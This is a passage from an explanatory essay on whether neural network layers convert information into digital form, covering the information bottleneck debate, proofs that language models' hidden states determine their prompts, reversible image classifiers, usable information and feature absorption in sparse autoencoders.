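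The original explanation of the difference uses a single unit. In a simplified version with four inputs, a tanh unit receives −2, −1, 1 or 2, all equally likely, and multiplies it by a weight that grows during training.

| Weight | Activations for −2, −1, 1 and 2 | Intervals occupied, out of 30 | Measured information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.02, −0.01, 0.01, 0.02 | 2 | 1 bit |
| 0.5 | −0.76, −0.46, 0.46, 0.76 | 4 | 2 bits |
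| 5 | −0.999999996, −0.9999, 0.9999, 0.999999996 | 2 | 1 bit |

The measured information rises and then falls, as in the two phases. But the four activations all differ at every weight, so the unit always carries 2 bits about its input. The apparent loss comes from rounding, which is not part of the network. A ReLU unit's output has no upper limit, so a growing weight spreads its positive activations further apart instead of squeezing them together.

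Two further results counted against the theory. Saxe and colleagues found just as much compression when they removed the randomness from the training steps. They also found networks that did well on new data without compressing, and networks that compressed without doing well.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, stated the underlying problem more generally. The networks are deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activations. If the input varies continuously, the mutual information between it and a layer is typically infinite, because exact real numbers can preserve unlimited detail. If the inputs come from a fixed list, each layer of a tanh network gives every input different activations for practically any choice of weights. The true mutual information for the 4,096 patterns therefore stays at 12 bits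 before, during and after training, which means that training does not compress it.

The two-input network seems to be an exception only because the two weights in each hidden unit are exactly equal and opposite, which makes the layer merge the pair 3 and 1 with the pair 2 and 0. If h1 were max(0, x1 − 0.99 × x2), its activation would be 2.01 for the first pair and 2 for the second, so the layer would distinguish them. A ReLU unit merges all the inputs for which it outputs zero, but other units in the same layer may still distinguish them.

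Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the 30-interval figure from the earlier experiments tracks clustering, not lost information. It falls when the activations for inputs of the same class move close together, because they then occupy fewer intervals. To make a real loss possible, they built networks that add a little random noise to every hidden activation, so that two inputs become hard to tell apart when their activations are closer together than the noise. Mutual information is finite in these networks, and in some of them it fell during training as the clusters tightened.

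The best defence of the conversion view is that the network doesn't need most of the information, even though the exact activations preserve almost all of it. Goldfeld and colleagues trained networks to read handwritten digits with different amounts of noise in the hidden layers, where activations ran from −1 to 1. A network without noise made about 50 errors on held-out digits. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, it made about 51, and with 0.2 about 86. If noise that blurs the fine differences between activations barely increases errors, the network's accuracy barely depends on those differences. We would then have a reason to leave them out of our description of the layer, based on how the network operates rather than on an arbitrary choice such as Chater's grouping of the sensor states.

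A coarser description doesn't guarantee conversion to digital form, however. Goldfeld and colleagues also examined a digit-reading network without added noise and recorded only whether each activation was above zero. Even then, nearly all of 10,000 pictures produced different patterns in the hidden layers, although two of those layers used max-pooling. Each pooling unit discards an exact position, but a layer has so many units that their combined outputs still identified the picture. Most single units in the third layer lost information during training, and pictures of the same digit moved closer together in the later layers, but the third layer as a whole still carried nearly all the information about which picture it was.

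Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, built the rounding into the network. Each activation could take only a small number of values, and the next layer received the rounded value, so they could calculate the mutual information exactly. In networks that learned the 4,096 patterns, the output layer first gained information and then compressed it. Among the hidden layers, only the last one compressed with tanh units, and none did with ReLU units. Larger networks had so many units that they lost no information even with coarse rounding.

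These exact results are better evidence for the network that copies its inputs than for the one that discards information as it goes, but they don't refute every version of the theory. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell used intervals that adapted to the range of the activations in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), and found compression in networks without flattening functions such as tanh. The amount of compression varied a good deal with the starting weights, and only compression in the last layer was associated with better results on new data. Schwartz-Ziv answered Saxe and colleagues in a dissertation, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), by listing later studies that had observed compression, some in ReLU networks. In one of these studies, compression appeared only when training penalised large weights.

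A defender of conversion can cite a result from Saxe and colleagues themselves. When only part of the input mattered for the task, the hidden layers' measured information about the irrelevant part fell, even while their total information about the input rose. This happened while the network was learning the task, with no separate compression phase. Like the original measurements, this result assumes some rounding or noise. On that assumption, it comes closer to what Dretske had in mind than a fall in total information would, because the networks lost information selectively.

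The dispute has weakened the original theory as a general account of deep learning. Training does not consistently include a phase in which the network compresses the whole input, and researchers have found no reliable link between such compression and success on new data. Activations commonly cluster by class, but whether this clustering loses information depends on how finely one distinguishes the activations.

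### Compression in language models

Recent studies of language models have returned to the idea of compression, usually by measuring how activations are arranged. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2025) compared the lists of numbers that various models assign to words with categories from classic psychology experiments, in which people judged, for instance, how typical a bird a robin is. The models' numbers grouped words into broad categories much as people do, but matched the finer judgements of typicality poorly. On a measure that combines the information bottleneck with a related theory of compression, the models' categories were more efficient than the human ones, which kept more nuance.

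This measure applies to groups that the researchers formed from the models' numbers, so it does not show that language models are better digitalisers than people. A model's initial lists of numbers for "robin" and "sparrow" are close, which makes "bird" easy to extract. But the lists still differ, so each carries the more specific information about which word it was.

*Layer by Layer* (Skean et al., 2025) examined how compression changes with depth. In models that predict the next token, the hidden states for a text were most compressed in the middle layers, meaning that they varied along fewer directions, and they spread out again towards the end. Hidden states from the middle layers also often gave better results than those from the last layer on other tasks, such as classifying texts. Later layers could not have recovered information about the text if compression had removed it, so the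 renewed spread shows that this kind of compression can occur without loss. There are also proofs that a language model's hidden states almost always determine the text it received.

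## The case that layers keep information and make it easier to use

If a language model's hidden states determine the text it received, its layers haven't discarded any of that text, so they haven't digitalised it in Dretske's sense. The layers may instead rearrange the information so that later steps can use it. Chater developed a version of this idea in 1989, using a cash register as one of his examples.

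### The cash register

Someone has a slip of paper with "6 + 3 + 2" on it, works out the sum on a cash register and writes down the answer, so the slip now reads "6 + 3 + 2; 11". The slip carries no new information, even though this feels like progress, because the three numbers already guaranteed that the answer was 11.

Chater showed that no process can add information about a source, just as the layers of a network cannot. A random element in the process adds information only about its own randomness. The rule holds even when the process uses background knowledge. A doctor who knows whose X-ray is on the screen can conclude that John has broken his collarbone, although the picture shows only that somebody has. But if we count the doctor's knowledge when we ask what information the conclusion carries, we must also count it for the X-ray, which then already carried the information about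 John.

Chater called the question of what processing achieves "Gibson's problem", after the psychologist James Gibson, who thought that the light reaching the eye already specifies the scene and that perceivers simply pick this information up. Chater pointed out that a video camera also picks up this information but does nothing with it.

His first answer was that processing converts information to digital form. The register's display shows 11 for both 6 + 3 + 2 and 2 + 9, so it carries the answer and nothing more specific about the sum. But the answer is just as useful on the slip, where the original numbers still appear beside it. We can also treat the register as Chater treated the ferret sensor. If we describe the key presses only as "a sum that comes to 11", the input already carries the answer in digital form, and the register has nothing to convert.

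Chater therefore added a causal condition, under which information is explicit relative to a process if some state carries it in digital form and that state can influence the process. The register makes the answer explicit for most people because they can respond directly to the numeral "11", but not to the property of being a sum that comes to 11. Someone quick enough at mental arithmetic can respond directly to that property too, so the answer was already explicit for them and the register doesn't help.

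Another of his examples is a heap of large red blocks and small green ones. A shovel takes whatever lies in one part of the table, so it can't pick out the red blocks until someone has sorted the heap into a red pile and a green pile. Then a block's place on the table guarantees its colour, so the information that a block is red is explicit relative to the shovel. It was already explicit relative to a loose net, because the small green blocks would have fallen through the mesh.

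On this account, a process can make information explicit without discarding any. The account also explains why the strange description of the ferret sensor doesn't make the detector redundant. The sensor may be in one of the states that guarantee a ferret, but nothing simpler than the detector responds to that fact. In a neural network, we know what the later process is, because each layer begins by computing weighted sums of the previous layer's activations.

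### Why different prompts lead to different hidden states

Language models seem to resemble the slip more than the display. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that, with probability 1, a trained language model gives every possible prompt a different hidden state. This makes the mapping from prompts to hidden states injective, so anyone with enough computing power could work back from a hidden state to its prompt.

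The theorem concerns decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models, in which a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. It makes four main assumptions:

- The vocabulary and the maximum length of a prompt are finite, so there are finitely many prompts.
- Each layer has at least one attention head, a component through which a token's hidden state can draw on earlier tokens.
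- Every component is real-analytic, which means that a power series gives its exact value around every point. This excludes functions with corners, such as max(0, x).
- The initial weights are random, drawn from a distribution with a density, such as a bell curve, and training consists of finitely many small steps that each follow the slope of the error.

Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 well-known models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, and found that all of them use analytic activation functions.

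The earlier two-input network, which merged the inputs (3, 1) and (2, 0), shows the idea of the proof. A unit that computes a·x1 + b·x2 gives these inputs the same value only if 3a + b = 2a, or b = −a, which is a line on a graph with axes a and b. The 16 possible inputs form 120 pairs, and the two inputs in each pair get the same value only if the point (a, b) is on a particular line through the origin. A randomly chosen point has probability 0 of falling on any of these lines, because lines have no area.

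For a full model, let θ stand for all the weights and r(s; θ) for the last token's hidden state, in the last layer, when the prompt is s. Two prompts s and s′ collide wherever the following function is zero:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

This function is analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. A single choice of weights that separates the two prompts is enough to rule out the first case. If the prompts differ in their last token or in length, one can choose weights that make the final hidden state record the last token and its position. If they differ only in earlier tokens, one can make an attention head copy the first token at which they differ into the final state. The weights that make a given pair of prompts collide therefore form a set with no volume. Since there are finitely many pairs, the weights that make at least one pair collide also form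 a set with no volume, and random initial weights avoid it with probability 1.

The probability of a collision is still 0 after any finite number of training steps, because a step can only stretch and bend the space of possible weights. Outside a set with no volume, it can't flatten a region that has volume into one that has none.

A transformer can keep different prompts distinct even though several of its components are not injective. Layer normalisation, for example, subtracts the average of a list of numbers from each of them and then rescales the results, so it gives the same output for 1, 2, 3 as for 2, 3, 4. If the input could be any list of real numbers, such a step would merge infinitely many inputs. But a prompt is one of finitely many sequences, and two prompts collide only if the weights happen to turn them into lists that such a step merges. Similarly, over all real numbers,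 every value of a·x1 + b·x2 comes from a whole line of inputs, but the 16 pairs of whole numbers nearly always get 16 different values.

An engineer can deliberately create collisions by giving two tokens exactly the same initial list of numbers. The model then can't distinguish prompts that differ only in those tokens.

### Looking for collisions and recovering text

The proof does not show how far apart the hidden states are, and two states that differ only in the thirtieth decimal place would be the same in any real computer. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages and computer code, and compared the final hidden states of every pair, about 5 billion pairs. They counted any distance under 0.000001 as a collision and found none in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two states were 0.001 apart in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle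 one and 0.620 in the last.

They then took the ten prompts whose states were closest together and added every token in the vocabulary to each, one at a time. This gave more than 343 billion pairs, again without a collision. The closest pairs they inspected in two of the models were pieces of code that differed only by a few blank lines at the end.

In another test, they put 10,000 different Wikipedia passages before the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox. Every model completed it with "dog", but the hidden states that produced this word were different for every passage. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two were 6.2 apart in the last layer.

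Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, found that in Llama and Qwen models the numbers in the hidden states get larger with depth, and the distances between neighbours grow roughly in proportion to the average size of a state. The growing distances therefore don't show that deeper layers separate prompts better.

Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from the hidden states. Each state depends only on the tokens so far, so the algorithm can recover the prompt one token at a time. It tries tokens from the vocabulary until one produces the observed state at the first position, then keeps that token and repeats the search at each later position. In the worst case, it has to try the whole vocabulary at every position, but it uses the slope of the error to try likely tokens first.

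SIPIT recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took over an hour. SIPIT also recovered every prompt from two larger models with weights rounded to 4 bits, trying less than 0.25% of the vocabulary per token on average.

The theorem shows that the last token's hidden state is enough to determine the whole prompt, but SIPIT recovers the prompt from the states at every position in a layer. Nikolaou and colleagues left efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work.

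Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a slower method that also works through the positions in order. It starts with an arbitrary list of numbers in place of a token, adjusts the list until the model produces nearly the right hidden state, and then looks for a real token nearby. With up to 2,000 candidate tokens per position, this method recovered 66.9% of 450 ten-token prompts exactly. With up to 10,000 candidates and twice as many adjustments, it recovered 97.5% of 200 prompts.

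Most errors involved very common tokens, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. The lists of numbers for these tokens are so close together that a small inaccuracy leads to the wrong token. The information was still there, since SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts on which Słowikowski and Majewski compared the two methods. They tested only GPT-2 Small, short English prompts and an attacker with full access to the model's weights.

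### What a hidden state carries in digital form

If only one prompt could have produced a hidden state, the most specific information the state carries about the prompt is its exact wording. The information that the prompt is in French, mentions a dog or asks a question is nested in that wording, so the state carries it in analog form. The same is true of every layer, because the last layer's states depend on the prompt only through the layers before it. So no layer converts any information about the prompt from analog to digital form.

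Most of the loss happens when the model picks the next token. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so one token carries at most 17 bits, while a 20-token prompt can carry up to 339.

By Dretske's test, the layers have recognised nothing, just like the program that gave each of 2,600 letter patterns its own label. This is an odd conclusion if, for example, a linear probe can tell French prompts from English ones at a late layer but not at an early one. The processing between those two layers has made the prompt's language easier to extract, and Dretske's distinction doesn't account for that.

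Nikolaou and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about the information bottleneck. They argue that if a model preserves its input, learning can't consist purely of each layer compressing what it receives. In a small experiment with GPT-2, they ended the same prompt with many different tokens and compared the resulting states. From the first layer to the last, the states' arrangement became simpler, varying along about 16 directions instead of 21, but the states didn't merge, and the smallest distance between them more than doubled.

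### Rounding, noise and the world outside the prompt

A defender of the conversion view could object that the theorem is about real numbers, while computers store numbers with finite precision. Von Strauss, who extended the proof to the last token's state at every layer, accepts that it does not strictly apply in that case. With finite precision, only finitely many weights are possible, so the argument about volume no longer holds.

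For long prompts, some collisions are unavoidable. A hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, so it can encode at most 65,536 bits. Once prompts are longer than about 3,860 tokens, which is well within the model's limit, there are more possible prompts than possible states. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, though, so this doesn't show that the model merges any texts that people write.

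Von Strauss found no collisions between real texts at 16 bits, or after rounding each activation to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits, which leaves only about 16 possible values for each activation, produced 1,713 colliding pairs in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, mostly in the deeper layers. These are far too few to support the conversion view. For a hidden state to carry "the prompt is in French" in digital form, the model would have to merge all French prompts, whatever their subject, length or wording, not just a few pairs of similar texts.

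A more promising reply is that we have reason to ignore fine differences between a network's activations if the network works almost as well when noise blurs them, as Goldfeld and colleagues found with handwritten digits. But this does not seem to hold for the differences that identify a prompt in a language model. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) added Gaussian noise to hidden states to stop an attacker from picking the right prompt from a list of candidates. None of the 1,536 kinds and amounts of noise gave even moderate privacy while keeping the model's predictions moderately accurate. One kind of noise cut the share of GPT-2 texts that a recovery program got exactly right from 94% to 0%, but it also harmed the model's predictions.

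Picking a prompt from a list of 50,000 candidates, a size Bell used, takes only about 16 bits, much less information than writing the prompt out. So noise could destroy most of a prompt's details and still leave it identifiable. Bell also trained a model with a different design that achieved moderate privacy and usefulness together, although it predicted text somewhat less well for the same amount of training. The link between predicting well and preserving the prompt may therefore come from the usual design of language models rather than from prediction itself.

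Noise also creates the problem that Suppes raised for gauges. Any prompt could have produced any noisy state, so if information requires certainty, the state carries none, even about whether the prompt was in French. Anyone who uses noise to defend conversion has to give up that requirement.

One can also object that what matters is information about the world. A hidden state from which the prompt "It is raining in Oslo" can be recovered does not carry the information that it is raining in Oslo if the person who typed the prompt was guessing. But the prompt might come from a perfectly reliable weather service that sometimes writes "It is raining in Oslo" and sometimes "Oslo has rain". The two prompts lead to different hidden states, yet each state may carry nothing more specific about the weather than that it is raining in Oslo. If so, each state carries that information in digital form relative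 to the weather.

But the prompt did too. If a prompt and a hidden state each guarantee the other, they carry the same information about everything, in the same form. Changing the source from the text to the weather changes what counts as digital, but it doesn't create a conversion between one layer and the next.

### Image classifiers that discard nothing until the end

Image classifiers are a harder case for this view because many contain pooling units, which discard information. To test whether a classifier needs to discard information, Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) built one, *i-RevNet*, entirely from reversible layers.

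Each layer of i-RevNet splits its activations into two halves, u and v. Leaving aside a step that rearranges the numbers, it computes the next two halves as follows:

u′ = v

v′ = u + F(v)

Here F is an ordinary stack of filters with learned weights. To undo the layer, one takes v from u′, computes F(v) again and subtracts it from v′. F itself does not have to be reversible. Suppose u is 3, v is 4 and F squares its input. The layer outputs 4 and 19. Squaring is not reversible, because 4 and −4 both give 16, but the output still contains the 4, so one can square it again and subtract 16 from 19 to recover the 3.

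Jacobsen and colleagues also replaced pooling. When their network reduces the height and width of its grid of activations, it moves the values into additional grids and discards none. Information is lost only at the end, when the network averages over all positions and computes a score for each of 1,000 labels. The team compared two versions of the network with standard networks on ImageNet.

| Network | Reversible up to the final steps | Weights | Pictures mislabelled |
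|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | No | 26 million | 24.7% |
| RevNet | No | 28 million | 25.2% |
| i-RevNet, larger version | Yes | 181 million | 24.7% |
| i-RevNet, smaller version | Yes | 29 million | 26.7% |

The larger version did as well as the ResNet but needed about seven times as many weights. At roughly equal size, the reversible network's error rate was 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher, a gap that Jacobsen and colleagues thought further engineering could narrow. The experiment shows that a classifier can do well without discarding information layer by layer, though ordinary classifiers may still discard it.

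i-RevNet's layers kept every detail of the pictures, yet pictures of the same class still moved closer together from layer to layer, and the classes became easier to separate. Both changes can therefore happen without a gradual loss of irrelevant detail, even though they look like one.

### Reading position, size and pose

In the networks that Hong and colleagues analysed, an object's position, size and pose were easiest to read from the deepest layers. If recognising an object meant discarding everything else about it, these properties would be harder to read from later stages of a visual system. A single weighted sum of pixels can't locate a chair if the chair and its background keep changing, but a weighted sum of activations that already distinguish chairs from backgrounds may be able to.

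Studies of the brain also suggest that late stages keep this kind of information. The inferior temporal cortex is a late stage in the pathway through which monkeys recognise objects. According to *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, earlier work had shown that weighted sums of neural responses there reveal an object's position, size and rotation, even in monkeys that had not learned a task with the objects. Training monkeys on objects made some of these properties easier to read from the responses. Accuracy for vertical position, which doesn't help to tell one object from another, rose by about a fifth.

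Other results give stronger support to the claim that information survives than to the claim that it becomes easier to read. *Position Information Encoded by Population Activity in Hierarchical Visual Areas* found in human brain scans that activity in late visual areas predicted an object's position about as accurately as activity in early ones, especially its horizontal position. Single neurons in late areas respond to objects over a wide region, but the pattern across many neurons can still indicate where an object is. *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* found that orientation could be read from every stage it examined in monkeys, though accuracy varied between stages.

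### Usable information

Showing that information has become easier to read requires a measure that can rise as a signal passes through a network. Ordinary mutual information can't rise this way, because no processing increases it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure that depends on what the receiver can compute.

Let V be the set of predictors available to the receiver, such as all those that use a single weighted sum. Each predictor takes a signal X and assigns a probability to every possible value of a target Y. If the true value gets probability p, the predictor's error is log2(1/p) bits. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average error that predictors in V can reach, or come arbitrarily close to, when they receive X. H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest they can reach without it. The usable information is the difference:

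I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible predictor, this is just the mutual information. If V is smaller, processing X can increase the usable information. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an encrypted message in principle carries as much information about an enemy's plans as the original text, since unlimited computing power would break the code. But a reader who can't break it gets almost no usable information until someone decrypts the message. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the point to networks, where a layer can hold a lot of information about a property in such a tangled form that little of it is usable.

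A reversible step can make information easier to use even in a very small network. Let x1 and x2 each be 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely, and let the target be whether they differ. The receiver can use only a single weighted sum of x1 and x2, which it turns into a probability that rises or falls steadily with the sum. Raising x1 from 0 to 1 makes the two inputs differ if x2 is 0 but match if x2 is 1, and the same holds with x1 and x2 swapped. No choice of weights can therefore do better than always answering 50%, so the usable information is 0 bits.

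We can now replace x2 with d, which is 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they don't. The sum of the two hidden units in the earlier network is d. The replacement is reversible, because x1 and d together determine x2. But the receiver can now read d directly, so the usable information rises to 1 bit.

| What the receiver gets | Total information about the inputs | Usable information about whether they differ | Usable information about x2 |
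|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | 2 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| x1 and d | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| x1, x2 and d | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The last column shows that once d has replaced x2, the receiver can no longer recover x2 with a weighted sum, although no information has been lost. A layer with room for all three numbers avoids this problem, just as the slip of paper has room for both the sum and its answer.

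Usable information is close to what Chater meant by explicit information, with V as the later process. But it comes in degrees and doesn't require certainty, so a probe that is right 93% of the time can count as evidence of it. It also measures what the best predictor in V could do with a signal, which may differ from what the network itself does with it.

The measure depends on the choice of V. For a network, weighted sums are a reasonable choice because the next layer begins by computing them, but the layers after that can together compute much more. If V includes everything the remaining layers could compute, a property may be as usable at an early layer as at a late one. A receiver with unlimited computing power could get exactly as much information from a language model's hidden states as from the prompt.

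## Whether the signal is a whole layer, a single feature or the output

People who disagree about whether networks convert information or keep it are often talking about different parts of the same network. In Goldfeld and colleagues' digit-reading network, for example, most single units in one layer lost information, but the layer as a whole lost very little. Language models likewise gave the same next word after thousands of passages that produced different hidden states. A unit, a layer and a printed word can all be signals in Dretske's sense, and each may have a different most specific content.

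### Five signals from one picture

An invented example shows why the choice of signal matters. An image classifier receives one of 100 equally likely images. Ten of them show dogs, including 2 that show golden retrievers. One of the classifier's layers gives every image a different list of activations. One unit in that layer has an activation above zero for the 10 dogs and for 6 cars. The layer also has a "dog" feature, a direction along which the activations are above zero only for the 10 dogs. The feature's strength is 0.9 for the 4 dogs that face the camera and 0.5 for the other 6. The classifier outputs the label "dog" for all 10 dogs and, by mistake, for one fox.

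The table shows what each signal carries when the image is of a dog facing the camera.

| Signal | Images that give the same state | Most specific information about the image | Bits | Form of "it shows a dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 1 | Which of the 100 images it is | 6.64 | Analog |
| One unit, above zero or not | 16 | A dog or a car | 2.64 | Not carried |
| Dog feature, read as a quantity | 4 | A dog facing the camera | 4.64 | Analog |
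| Dog feature, read as on or off | 10 | A dog | 3.32 | Digital |
| Printed label | 11 | A dog or the fox | 3.18 | Not carried |

The whole layer responds differently to every image, so by Dretske's test it classifies nothing. The other four signals all classify, but only the dog feature separates dogs from everything else. Its strength also varies with the dog's pose, so the feature carries "it shows a dog" in analog form when read as a quantity and in digital form when read only as on or off, as Chater's point about idealisations would lead us to expect.

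The example makes reading the feature as a quantity look simpler than it usually is. In a real network, the feature's exact strength would probably differ for each of the ten dogs, so that number alone would identify the image whenever the feature was on.

The printed label or word is the easiest signal to accept as a classification, because it comes from a fixed list. But the information it carries about the input can be awkward to state. If a language model always prints its most probable token, then "dog" carries the information that the prompt was one of those that make the model print "dog", and these prompts may have no topic in common.

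### How researchers split a layer into features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) recall that researchers first hoped to explain networks unit by unit, but found that one unit often responds to several unrelated things, like the unit that responds to both dogs and cars. The usual explanation is superposition, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe in *A is for Absorption*. A network can represent far more concepts than it has units if each concept has its own direction and the directions overlap slightly.

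Two units, for example, can represent three features if the directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first feature is present, the units' activations are 1 and 0. A weighted sum along the first direction gives 1. Along either of the others it gives −0.5, which a rectifying function turns into 0. A later step can therefore pick out the right feature, even though the first unit is used for all three. If the second and third features are present together, however, the sums along their directions are only 0.5 each, so sharing works well only when few features are present at once.

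A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to undo this sharing. It turns a layer's activations x into a longer list f, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here each W is a table of weights, each b is a list of constants, and σ is a function whose output is never negative. Researchers call the entries of f latents. Training reduces the difference between x and the rebuilt x̂, and either penalises the sum of the latents or limits how many can be above zero, so only a few are on for any one input. Each latent adds its own direction to the rebuilt activations, in proportion to its strength. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) typically turned 768 numbers representing an image into 6,144 latents, with at most 64 on at a time.

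Researchers usually name a latent after the inputs that turn it on most strongly. But when a latent is on, we learn only that the input is one of those that turn it on, which may be a long list of alternatives. Grandien and colleagues found a general "pool" latent, with narrower ones beneath it for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. The image representations came from a model trained on pictures with captions, where one word covers all three. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a latent in GPT-2 Small that is on for words such as "today", "morning" and "weekdays", and weakly on for "Republican" and "Democrat".

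If this second latent is treated as simply on or off, its being on carries at most the information that the word is about time or names a party. Its strength may carry more, because if no party name ever produces a high value, a high value guarantees that the word is about time. Researchers could get the same result by counting the latent as on only above some higher threshold, but then the content of the "on" state would depend on the threshold they chose.

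### General features with holes in them

Autoencoders with more latents tend to replace a general latent with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In an autoencoder for Google's language model Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens that begin with a small "l" and another for those that begin with a capital "L". Each latent carries the information that a token begins with L only in analog form, because that information is nested in the more specific information about which case the letter is in. The fact that one or the other latent is on carries it in digital form.

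The general latent may also survive but have exceptions. Suppose an autoencoder for the 100 images has a "dog" latent and a "retriever" latent. If the dog latent is on for all 10 dogs, it carries log2(100/10) = 3.32 bits when on. The retriever latent carries log2(100/2) = 5.64 bits when on, and "dog" is nested in "golden retriever". Now suppose the dog latent stays off for the two retrievers. It is then on for only 8 images, so it carries log2(100/8) = 3.64 bits when on, the information that the image shows a dog of another breed. For the two retrievers, only the retriever latent carries the information that the image shows a dog, and it does so in analog form. Chanin and colleagues named this pattern "feature absorption".

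| Image | Number of images | Dog and retriever latents without absorption | Dog and retriever latents with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden retriever | 2 | On, on | Off, on |
| Dog of another breed | 8 | On, off | On, off |
| No dog | 90 | Off, off | Off, off |

Absorption removes no information from the pair of latents, because with or without it they have three joint states, which separate the same three groups of images and carry 0.54 bits on average. But with absorption, neither latent alone carries "dog" in digital form any longer, and anyone who relies on the dog latent to find dogs will miss a fifth of them.

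The penalty on latents explains why this happens. Let d and r be perpendicular directions of length 1, and suppose the activations are d + r for a retriever and d for any other dog. Chanin and colleagues considered a family of autoencoders in which a share δ of the general feature, from 0 to 1, has moved into the specific latent:

- The dog latent is max(0, (d − δr)·x), and its direction is d.
- The retriever latent is max(0, r·x), and its direction is r + δd.

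For a retriever, the latents are 1 − δ and 1, and the rebuilt activations are (1 − δ)d + r + δd = d + r. For another dog, the latents are 1 and 0, and the rebuilt activations are d. Both are exact for any δ. But the latents for a retriever add up to 2 − δ, so the average total over the 100 images is 0.02 × (2 − δ) + 0.08. This falls from 0.12 with no absorption to 0.10 with full absorption, so a penalty on the total favours absorption.

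Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data containing four features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When the second occurred only together with the first, the latent for the first turned off whenever the second was present. When the first feature's strength also varied slightly, its latent sometimes stayed on at 0.22 instead of 1. In the dog example, such partial absorption would leave the dog latent faintly on for a retriever. The latent would then carry the information that the animal is a dog by being on at all, and could also carry the information that it is a retriever through its exact strength.

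They also found a clear case in Gemma-2-2B, using prompts that ask for the first letter of a word. One latent seemed to detect tokens beginning with "S", but it stayed off for the token "short", and a separate "short" latent came on instead. The "short" latent's direction overlapped with that of a linear probe for an initial "S" only about a fifth as much as the main latent's did. But it was about five times as strong, so it supplied a similar amount of the "S" direction. Switching off the "short" latent affected the model's answer far more than switching off any other. After the researchers removed the part of it along the probe's direction, switching off the rest made little difference.

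The model still had the information that "short" begins with "S", but the autoencoder's description of the model left it out. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder for language models that they tested, including hundreds of published ones. They found more of it in autoencoders with more latents or with fewer active at once. Their count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases in which the general latent is only weakened. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026, on a later method that uses groups of directions) measures these partial cases as well.

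### Autoencoders that keep the general feature on

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training to discourage absorption. Their autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B had 65,536 latents, but the first 2,048 also had to reconstruct the activations on their own, as did the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. If the "dog" latent is among the first 2,048 and the "retriever" latent comes later, the dog latent still has to be active for retrievers, because the first 2,048 must represent them without the retriever latent.

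With an average of 40 latents active per token, the nested autoencoder had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter test, compared with 0.49 for a standard design. It needed about one latent per letter, compared with about three for the standard one. However, it accounted for 70% of the variation in the activations instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. The nested groups can also correspond to a human classification. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment on wildlife photographs in which latents in later groups tended to respond to narrower branches of the tree of species.

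If the dog latent is guaranteed to be on whenever the retriever latent is, the dog latent's information is nested in the retriever latent's. Researchers often look for general and specific features by checking which latents are on only when another is on. Cao and colleagues argue that this test isn't enough. By that test, a latent for party names counted as a special case of the "time" latent, and a latent that was on for about a fifth of all tokens and had no apparent meaning counted as the general form of most of the others.

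On Dretske's definition these are real cases of nesting, provided the guarantee is not an accident. Being a party name does guarantee being a time word or a party name. The label "time" is wrong because it describes only part of what turns the latent on. Cao and colleagues also required the directions of both latents to align with the narrower concept's direction, as estimated by a probe. This tests what the latents contribute to the activations as well as when they are on. Their own design allows a specific latent to be on only if its general latent is on too. It produced more pairs that met both conditions than the nested or standard designs, although some of its pairs still failed.

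Even when latents turn on and off in the right pattern, their strengths can be a problem. Grandien and colleagues compared six designs on images, and in most cases linked two latents if the general one was on about 90% of the time when the specific one was. When both latents in a pair were on, a stronger specific latent often went with a weaker general one, which they call soft absorption. Most designs gave hierarchies of only two levels, though one nested design placed more than 1,000 latents at the third level or deeper. A design that imposed the hierarchy from the start made the pairs come on together reliably, but its supposedly specific latents were no more specific than the general ones.

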